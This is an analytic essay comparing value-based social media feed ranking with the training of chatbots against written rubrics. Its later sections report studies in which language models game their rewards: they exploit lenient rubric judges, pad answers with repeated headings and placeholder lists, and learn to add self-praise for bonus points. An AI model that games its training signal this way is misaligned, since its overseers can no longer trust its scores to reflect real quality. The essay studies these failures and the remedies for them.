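The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* lets users decide how much they want to see of each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. GPT-4o reads a post, including its images and links, and scores every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's ranking score is the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's weight:

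S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

X's own order only breaks ties, although the posts come from X's For You feed and have therefore already passed its engagement ranking.

In an invented example, a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and everything else to 0.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Those ghouls across the aisle just voted to let our grandparents FREEZE" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
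| A woman thanks the neighbours who found her dog | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A colleague announces a promotion | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The insulting post comes first because anger on behalf of cold grandparents is a form of caring. GPT-4o might score it differently, but one of the two sample posts in its prompt supports this reading. The sample accuses snipers of shooting people who carried white flags, and the researchers gave it a 6 for caring. Hostility isn't one of the 19 values, so a user can't directly ask for less of it, and asking for more caring could bring more outrage.

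The researchers tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by their values. In March 2025, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values and compared pairs of feeds built from posts in their own For You timelines. In each pair, one feed was ranked by X and the other by a value the participant held strongly. Participants picked the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

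The rate was 90% for caring but only 47% for interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting or harming others). Interpersonal conformity is probably the closest of the 19 values to civility, though only 17 participants were tested on it.

In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell which feed was theirs, they could tell in about 45% and 23% of the comparisons, respectively. Adding still more sliders made little further difference.

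People can recognize a feed without wanting it, and their settings don't always reflect their values. In separate interviews, one user raised the achievement setting to get posts about AI. Another cared about nature but lowered that setting because people on Twitter "are just going to amplify the worst part" of the subject.

### A library of 78 values

Alexandria, a browser extension that Kolluri and colleagues built, lets users choose from a much longer list. The researchers collected 145 values from six frameworks, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped values that a single post can't express, then merged those that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78. One dropped value was diversity of content. No system that scores posts one at a time can measure it, because a feed can consist entirely of thoughtful, compassionate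 posts from one party.

GPT-4o-mini gives each post a score of 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has selected. Users can promote or demote a value with a strength from 0.1 to 1, and the extension adds up the weighted scores as the slider system does. The extension fetches about 70 posts at a time and takes five to ten seconds to reorder them.

Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 users, ten of whom preferred the full library to the single framework they had tried first. They then had 257 people use the extension for ten minutes. The 44 who had the full library adjusted roughly 38 values on average, about half of the total. They also seemed to choose more precisely. The average weight for "equality" was 0.50 among people with only one framework and 0.07 among people with the full library, who could choose "tolerance" or "broadminded" instead.

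The researchers gave the users' weights to three language models and asked them to tell each reranked feed from X's. The models were right 71.3% of the time on average, ranging from 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 77% for Gemini 2.5. This is evidence that the ranking moved posts in the intended direction, but not that users would notice, because the researchers didn't ask people to recognize the feeds.

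On average, participants promoted cheerful, useful and well-made posts and demoted spam, so most people may not choose a hostile feed. But an average doesn't show what the strongest partisans chose, and they matter most for this problem.

### Feeds steered by typed instructions

A user who can type instructions doesn't need a list of values. For example, the instruction "Tell me what Republicans are doing, but leave out the sneering" combines a topic with a limit on tone, which no single slider can do.

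People find such instructions hard to write, though. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and style. The other half wrote a second description with written advice covering similar points. For each person, a language model built feeds from both descriptions, using posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users create and share their own feeds.

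| Second description | Preferred its feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Only the interview made a significant difference. One participant had asked for sports news without naming any sports and got mostly soccer. Another wanted news of "my community" but hadn't said where it was. These omissions are the same kind of problem as the missing rules in the 2023 prompts, and they occurred even though each author was writing for a single reader.

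The interview can also lead to rules the user never asked for. One participant asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. The description, which a model wrote from the interview, penalized posts urging readers to call their representatives, even if they linked to a source. The participant may well have wanted this, but people who approve a page of such rules may not notice that one rule hides most campaigning.

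Other systems give the model a smaller role. In *PILOT* (2025), the model turns a request into rules that the user can review, pause or undo, but it never scores posts. In *Bonsai* (2025), the model turns the request into search terms and looks for existing feeds and lists that match. Users can check more of what the model did in these systems, but keyword matching can't separate sneering posts from critical ones.

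Large platforms have begun offering simpler versions. In February 2026, Meta's app Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which lets a user change their feed for three days by publishing a post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts". Other people can repost the request to change their own feeds in the same way, according to The Indian Express' *No more menu diving*. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of such controls, reports two changes in June. Threads added private requests lasting one, three or seven days, and Instagram let users view and edit the topics behind their main feed, as they could already do for its short-video feed since December 2025. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a Bluesky feed whose workings users can inspect and change.

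Meta's controls mostly let users adjust topics, for example by asking for more baseball or less stressful news. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* predicts that few people will use them consistently, because few people use the privacy settings they ask for. If so, the platform's default will remain the rubric for nearly everyone.

### When the harm falls on someone else

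Personal choice works well when the person choosing also bears the consequences. A fan who filters out spoilers affects no one else. But readers of hostile posts may go on to insult, threaten or refuse to hire people who never saw the posts.

Suppose 1,000 people each see 10 hostile posts a day under the default ranking. When the platform offers controls, 900 of them cut this to 1, and the other 100 ask for 40.

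| Arrangement | Hostile posts seen each day, in total | People who see more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Default ranking | 10,000 | 0 |
| Users choose | 4,900 | 100 |
| A shared rubric that leaves everyone with one | 1,000 | 0 |

Personal choice halves the harm to others if that harm is proportional to the number of posts seen, but makes it worse if most threats come from people who see a great many such posts. The experiment on X doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because it measured participants' average feelings after a week, not what the angriest of them did to other people.

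Supporters of personal choice can reasonably reply that adults may buy a newspaper full of contempt for the other party, and the law punishes only those readers who go on to make threats. A platform could likewise remove threats without restricting what people read. This works for harms that a moderator can see, but it does little about harms such as an employer quietly rejecting applicants from the other party.

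Kolluri and colleagues recognize the conflict between autonomy and societal outcomes. They suggest nudging users towards more varied posts. This may help people who drifted into a hostile feed, but it seems unlikely to change the minds of those who asked for one.

Some users might also prefer a shared rule to their own choice, a preference that a slider for their own feed can't express. For example, a partisan may want hostile posts only because the other side is reading them too, and would happily give them up if everyone did.

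### Principles from a thousand people

A public that deliberates could write such a shared rule. The best-known attempts concern chatbots. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their votes, and the researchers kept statements with broad support in both. They merged duplicates, reworded the statements as instructions and trained a model to follow them.

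The statements that failed to win over both groups included one that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. These two express the conflict between a reader's choice and harm to others, and the method left both out. A feed still has to rank hostile posts, so whoever runs the software would have to decide how far they drop.

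*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the moral graph, a method that tries to identify the values behind such disagreements. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI system should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about having an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in making the choice, so people who disagreed about abortion could still name similar concerns. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. Each yes supports an arrow from the first value to the second, and for a given situation the method favours the values that the arrows lead to. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well.

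For a feed, the question might be what to look for in an angry political post. One person might say "whether it tells me who got hurt", and another "whether it helps me understand why people voted for this". The graph could rank the first answer higher when an injustice has just come to light and the second higher in a long-running dispute. This would treat justified anger better than a fixed penalty does. But the judge model would have to classify each post as one situation or the other, and the two parties would often disagree about the classification.

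Principles for a chatbot can also work badly for ranking posts. The public in the Anthropic project wanted balanced information that reflects all sides, which is reasonable for an assistant's answer. But a feed can be balanced even when every post in it is one-sided, and applying this principle to each post would penalize a flood victim who describes only her own house.

A feed's principles also affect a different public than a chatbot's, because they restrict how many people see what others have written rather than what a company's product writes. The people consulted should therefore include those who post a lot, and especially those whose posts the rubric would demote. The 100 users who wanted hostile feeds would get a vote but would presumably be outvoted. Meeting the societal goal would then mean overriding them, which is easier to defend if they had a fair chance to argue their case.

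### When majorities go round in a circle

A vote may have no stable winner even if each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose a platform offers three rubrics. "Calm" demotes every kind of partisan hostility. "Guard" demotes only support for violence and for discarding election results. "Time" shows the newest posts first and uses no judge model.

| Group | Share of voters | First choice | Second | Third |
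|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tired of fighting | 40% | Calm | Guard | Time |
| Campaigners | 35% | Guard | Time | Calm |
| People who distrust judge models | 25% | Time | Calm | Guard |

Each group's ranking makes sense. The campaigners want to protect elections but would rather have no rubric than one that penalizes their angry posts. The last group would sooner accept a rule about tone than one that lets a model decide who threatens democracy.

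Calm beats Guard by 65% to 35%, Guard beats Time by 75% to 25%, and Time beats Calm by 60% to 40%. Whichever rubric the platform adopts, a majority prefers another. If the platform holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the third rubric, the third rubric always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

Holding a single vote doesn't remove the problem, because the winner depends on how the votes are counted. Calm wins if only first choices count. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, Guard wins with 110 points per 100 voters, against 105 for Calm and 85 for Time.

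Voting on a single number is safer. Suppose the public has accepted a rubric and only needs to decide how many yes answers should demote a post. If five voters favour 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8, and each prefers numbers closer to their favourite, the middle choice of 4 beats every other number in a head-to-head vote. Cycles can return when people vote on several weights at once, such as one for insults and another for attacks on elections, as they would if they voted on the whole rubric.

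### Agreement in place of a description

Bridging-based ranking doesn't require anyone to describe the goal. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses "bridging" for systems that increase understanding and trust across divides. In a feed, this usually means promoting posts that people on different sides both approve of.

A simple version multiplies the two sides' approval rates. Polis uses a similar multiplication to find statements that each group supports. In this invented example, the parties are the same size.

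| Post | Party A approves | Party B approves | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to party B | 95% | 15% | 55% | .14 |
| True report that party B's governor defied a court | 90% | 20% | 55% | .18 |
| Explanation of a compromise on road repairs | 50% | 50% | 50% | .25 |
| Insult to a small religious sect | 55% | 55% | 55% | .30 |

An average ranks the explanation last. The product ranks it above the partisan insult, as the method's designers would hope, because strong approval from one side can't make up for rejection by the other. A reader who wants insults to party B loses out, as they would under a collective rubric. But the insult to the sect ranks first, because the method penalizes hostility only if the objection comes from a group it counts.

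The true report scores little better than the partisan insult because bridging rewards approval, and people often disapprove of accurate news about their own side. Bridging would probably also have ranked the abolitionists of 1850 low, since politicians in both main parties supported the compromise that abolitionists attacked.

The choice of divide matters too. Suppose a platform has four equal groups of users.

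| Post | City, party A | City, party B | Country, party A | Country, party B | Product by party | Product by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of farm subsidies | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% | .36 | .27 |
| In favour of cancelling student debt | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | .32 | .36 |

The farm post ranks higher if the platform bridges parties, and the student debt post ranks higher if the platform bridges city and country, even though everyone's opinions are the same in both cases. The difference comes from someone's decision about which division most needs healing, which is a judgment about society much like choosing a construct.

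X's Community Notes, which attach explanations written by users to misleading posts, avoid naming the groups. The software predicts each person's rating of a note as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from past ratings. The term iₙ is how helpful the note is beyond what shared viewpoints explain, and X shows notes whose iₙ is high enough. The inferred viewpoints reflect whichever divide best explains how people have rated notes, which may not be the most harmful one.

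Bridging also needs reactions from both sides, and most posts reach too few people to get them. The Diverse Approval ranking in the six-month study used a language model's predictions of those reactions instead. This is practical, but it brings back a judge model, which predicts people's opinions instead of applying a written rule.

### A public minimum with personal weights above it

A platform could combine these approaches by applying a shared rule to every feed and letting users set their own weights for everything the rule allows.

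A shared minimum has to work as a limit, because a user's personal weights can outweigh a penalty. Suppose the shared rule subtracts one point for each yes from the hostility rubric, and a user sets the sliders for power and independent thought to 1. A contemptuous post scores 5 and 4 on those values and gets five yeses, so its total is 4. A fair criticism scores 2 and 1 with one yes, so its total is 2. The contemptuous post still ranks first. To enforce a limit, the software could, for instance, first move posts with four or more yeses to the bottom of every feed, then sort the rest by personal weights.

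A limit on quantity would be gentler. If the platform capped hostile posts at ten a day per user in the earlier example, the 900 users who wanted one would still see one, and the 100 who wanted 40 would see ten. The daily total would fall from 4,900 to 1,900, and nobody would see more than under the default ranking.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests a relative limit, under which users could change how common a value is in their feed only within some percentile of the whole population. This restrains people with unusual settings, but the limit shifts as other users change theirs. If most users started asking for more contempt, the limit would rise just when a societal goal would require less.

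*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a daily algorithm ballot. Users answer one question about what the feed should favour that day, and the result adjusts everyone's ranking until the next morning. In the paper's example, local news rises by 30% and viral posts fall by 20%, while each person's interests still count. Nobody has tested the idea, and its designers worry about low turnout and manipulation. A daily vote could also produce its worst decisions after an assassination or a disputed election, when many people are furious at once, so a minimum standard meant to restrain hostility should probably change more slowly.

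The hardest question is what to include in the minimum. Support for political violence is a strong candidate, because its harm falls mainly on others. Users can decide for themselves about topics and humour. Ordinary contempt for the other party lies between these cases, and it is mostly what the feed experiments reduced. Including it would override many more users' preferences, but leaving it out would give up much of the original goal.

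Users can also leave a feed, and on Bluesky they can switch to another in seconds. A minimum set in one feed therefore applies only to the people who keep using it. If a stricter rule sent the 100 keenest readers of hostile posts to an app without such a rule, the platform's own figures would improve without making the people those readers threaten any safer.

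## What does this share with specifying values for AI systems in general?

AI companies also write goals in words for the language models behind chatbots. A judge model scores a chatbot's answers against these goals, much as a model scores posts in a feed, but the company then uses the scores to train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. Researchers have measured the effects of prolonging this training, but no feed experiment has tested anything similar. Feed experiments have measured effects on people, while studies of training often use another model to judge whether the answers improved.

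### How a text trains a chatbot

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. The method has six steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts meant to draw out harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticizes its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it, often several times with different principles.
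3. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers.
4. That model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
5. The researchers train a preference model, which can score any answer, on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness.
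6. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, adjusts the chatbot so that the preference model gives its answers higher scores.

Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores directly, without a preference model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, guided by a reference answer. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely.

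In this invented example, a user says their father has chest pain and a numb arm. The weights for essential, important and optional items and for pitfalls come from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Rubric item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says what to do while waiting | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the symptoms are urgent | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
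| Avoids claiming a certain diagnosis | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score (weight earned ÷ total weight) | | .66 | 1.00 | .34 |

The average is .67, so training on these three answers would push the model towards B and away from C.

On HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors, the best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of that gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain that way.

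A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The AAPA rubric is also a fixed list, since it applies the same eight criteria to a post about a flood and a post about a stolen election.

### A score that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes heavily for an imperfect score. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model (another name for a preference model) stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized answers to score well on a small one, and checked the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but then the large model's score fell while the small model's score kept rising.

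To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Its unit is the nat. If software writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the distance, these formulas fitted the large model's score:

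R = d(α − βd) when picking the best of n answers

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly the small model's faults reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best answer gives its largest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than random ones. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

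Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly happens because optimized answers become unlike the ones the reward model was trained on, so its scores become less accurate. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall, because if a score is the true quality plus independent noise that follows a bell curve, as in the earlier equation s = h + e, the true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train without a separate reward model, and correcting for the length of the answers didn't remove it.

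### Models that exploit their rubrics

The same curve appears when the score comes from a written rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in training, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. By then the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

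A stronger judge that was merely harsher would give lower scores throughout. It wouldn't produce a score that falls while the other one rises.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's misreading from faults in the rubric, as the earlier equation M − h = (M − R) + (R − h) does.

To measure misreading, three leading models applied the same rubrics as the training judge. The comparison covered only criteria that the judge had newly marked as met by the trained model. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typically, the judge gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for hinting at something instead of stating it, or for being on roughly the right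 topic.

The better judge didn't fix the rubrics. On medical prompts, the three models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, and the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as follows on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
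| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults. A model can earn points on such a rubric by saying more, whether or not the additions are true or useful. The researchers note that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

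Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced faults into the judge by adding half a point whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. On HealthBench, a model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the original model.

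Models found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Feeds may have a similar problem. Calm wording often goes with fair criticism, so people who want to keep contempt in their posts may discover early that calm wording helps those posts rank higher.

Exploitation isn't inevitable, since in the other two settings the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature appeared too rarely in the answers for the model to discover it in time. One weakness of all three studies is that the judge of true quality is another language model, which may share some of the training judge's preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, as did Yang and colleagues.

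### What carries over

The medical chatbot rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain, and training against them produced bloated answers. The AAPA rubric lists only what a post shouldn't contain, so strong optimization would favour posts that say as little as possible about politics. Designers can check for either problem before ranking or training starts by adding up how much of a rubric's weight is for including things and how much is for leaving things out.

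Rubrics seem to benefit from both positive and negative criteria. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested rubrics for the search product Yuanbao on 2,000 pairs of results that people had compared. The judge model agreed with people on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, while giving all the criteria equal weight lowered it by only 0.3. Weights may still matter for feeds, because average agreement barely reflects performance on rare cases, such as a post that calmly calls for overturning an election.

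Platforms could borrow the measure of new credits from Mahmoud and colleagues. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three stronger models on about 83% of the medical criteria, but this agreement rate did not reveal that most new credits would eventually be wrong. A platform could select authors whose posts often moved down last month and now pass, and have people check what share of the newly passing posts still express contempt. That would show whether authors were exploiting the judge, which checking a random sample of posts could easily miss.

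Both cases also raise the question of who writes the text. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. They also argue that anyone who deploys an AI system has to choose some principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden. Jia and colleagues similarly say that every feed makes some opinions less visible.

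Feeds can teach chatbot designers to consider people who are affected by a system but may not have agreed to its rules. Authors whose posts the rubric demotes are an obvious example. The people a chatbot affects in this way are easier to overlook. A landlord may be delighted with a chatbot's letter to a tenant, but a survey of the chatbot's users would never reach the tenant.

### What is different

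Feed experiments have used very little optimization. The ranking that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X cut AAPA posts from about a tenth of what people saw to about a hundredth. If nothing else about the mix of posts changed, that is a shift of about 0.07 nats. The tests by Gao and colleagues went as far as 6 to 10 nats. The comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues warn that the same distance can mean different amounts of optimization under different methods. But the difference is large enough that the lack of collapse in the feed experiments is unsurprising.

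A platform could shift the feed much further. If a rubric alone chose the top post from X's roughly 1,700 candidates, the shift would be about 6.4 nats.

The two kinds of system also face different opponents. Training scores a model's every attempt and optimizes only for that score, so a habit disappears as soon as it stops raising the score. People who post have their own aims, and learn about the ranking only from scattered signs such as how many likes they got. They may find a loophole more slowly, but they are harder to correct, because a company that can restore last week's version of its model can't make a political party forget which wording works. The two opponents become more alike if parties use language models to test drafts against a copy of the rubric.

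Another difference is that a chatbot's rubric usually describes a good answer, which a judge can read, while a societal rubric is meant to change what people feel and do. No judge can see that change in a post, so researchers had to randomly assign people to feeds and survey them afterwards.

Chatbot designers could more often compare outcomes for the people who use different versions of a model, as feed experiments do. They already have a baseline, the model as it was before training. Mahmoud and colleagues used that baseline, but they compared the two models' answers rather than outcomes for the people who used them. Someone who wants a chatbot to help patients could assign some patients to the old model and others to the new one, then compare how many in each group got treatment in time.

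### Are feeds a good trial ground for alignment?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers have mostly carried ideas from alignment to feeds. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes that designers of recommender systems, which pick items for users, draw on alignment research to learn complex values from the people affected. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* similarly applies ideas from work on chatbots to feeds. If the problems are alike, researchers might also use feeds to practise solving them before the stakes get higher.

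There is a good case for using feeds to test written values. A feed can put a value in front of real people who disagree about politics, and a platform can switch the ranking off if it does harm. Every step can be tested, from the choice of a construct to the final survey. Such tests can reveal problems that a more accurate judge model wouldn't, such as the gap between warmth and democratic commitment. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) says that proposed solutions will need modelling and simulation, but a simulation can't show whether its assumptions about people's attitudes are right.

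The case against is that sorting a fixed set of posts is too weak to reveal the failures that most worry alignment researchers. If Yang and colleagues had stopped their medical run at step 200, when both judges' scores had been rising, they would probably have concluded that the rubric worked. A week of reranking by a fixed rule is like stopping that run early. A sorter can also choose only among posts that somebody wrote, whereas a trained model can fill a page with placeholder lists that hardly anyone would write. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not apply to models that can.

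This objection doesn't hold for all sorting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which picking the highest-scoring of many answers must eventually make results worse, even though nothing is trained. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same tendency in models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with inflated scores.

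A platform could in principle reproduce the curve by ranking feeds more and more strongly by a rubric and measuring the effect on readers at each strength. But it would have to worsen some people's feeds on purpose to find the point where the harm begins, whereas a laboratory can overtrain a model and delete it before anyone uses it.

Feeds therefore seem a good place to test whether a written goal is the right one and whether meeting it helps people. So far, they have been less useful for learning how a rubric holds up under optimization pressure. The two-degree result on X doesn't show that a rubric is safe to train on, because the experiment didn't apply that pressure.

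### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to keep a measure of success that nobody optimizes. In their medical run, Yang and colleagues could have used such a measure to stop training around step 240, avoiding a loss of about three points. The stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the score from the three stronger models peaked.

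For a feed tuned to raise warmth, the separate measure could be support for undemocratic practices or how much people know about the news. This measure has to stay out of the tuning. If a team tries 50 rankings and keeps the one with the best survey results, it has tuned the feed to the survey as well.

Limits on optimization help more modestly. Trainers often penalize a model for moving far from the original. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given distance from the original. A well-set penalty can therefore prevent a collapse, but it doesn't improve the rubric.

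Selecting less strictly by score gives similarly limited gains. In the robot study, choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, reduced the damage somewhat, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success. Bai and colleagues instead limited the judge's confidence. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100 percent, so they capped that probability at 60 percent, and the chatbot's answers became less extreme.

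On a feed, the simplest limit is a cap on how many places a post can drop. It protects authors from the judge's worst mistakes without anyone having to identify them, but it also leaves more of the truly hostile posts where people will see them.

Some direct evidence supports using several criteria or rubrics. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick worked every time. On science questions, the largest model's score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were left out. The peak hardly changed. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none, and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse still.

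The method works better when it drops similar criteria together, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion still rewards the same trick. This matters for the 2023 AAPA rubric because emotion counts towards all eight attitudes. If each attitude had an independent 50% chance of being left out, emotion would still affect the score 255 times out of 256. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes training in which a rubric's total score rises while its separate dimensions diverge, which is another reason to track each attitude as well as the sum. Anything that all the criteria leave out will still be missing from the score, however they are combined.

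The last remedy is to revise the text regularly. Bai and colleagues had to do this when their chatbot became too harsh and began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this by reading the answers rather than measuring it.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to 16. They didn't test this. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies this idea with rubrics that change as the model in training finds new evidence and behaviour. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that existing remedies act during training and leave the rubric's faults in place, and proposes repairing those faults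 before training.

A platform could add the rules missing from the 2023 AAPA prompts in advance, but it will need to revise them later as people who write posts find new tricks. A chatbot company can make such revisions between training runs without asking the model, but a platform that changes its rubric also changes which people get heard. If the public helped write the first version and a product team then quietly edited it every month, the feed would soon follow rules that nobody outside the team had agreed to.
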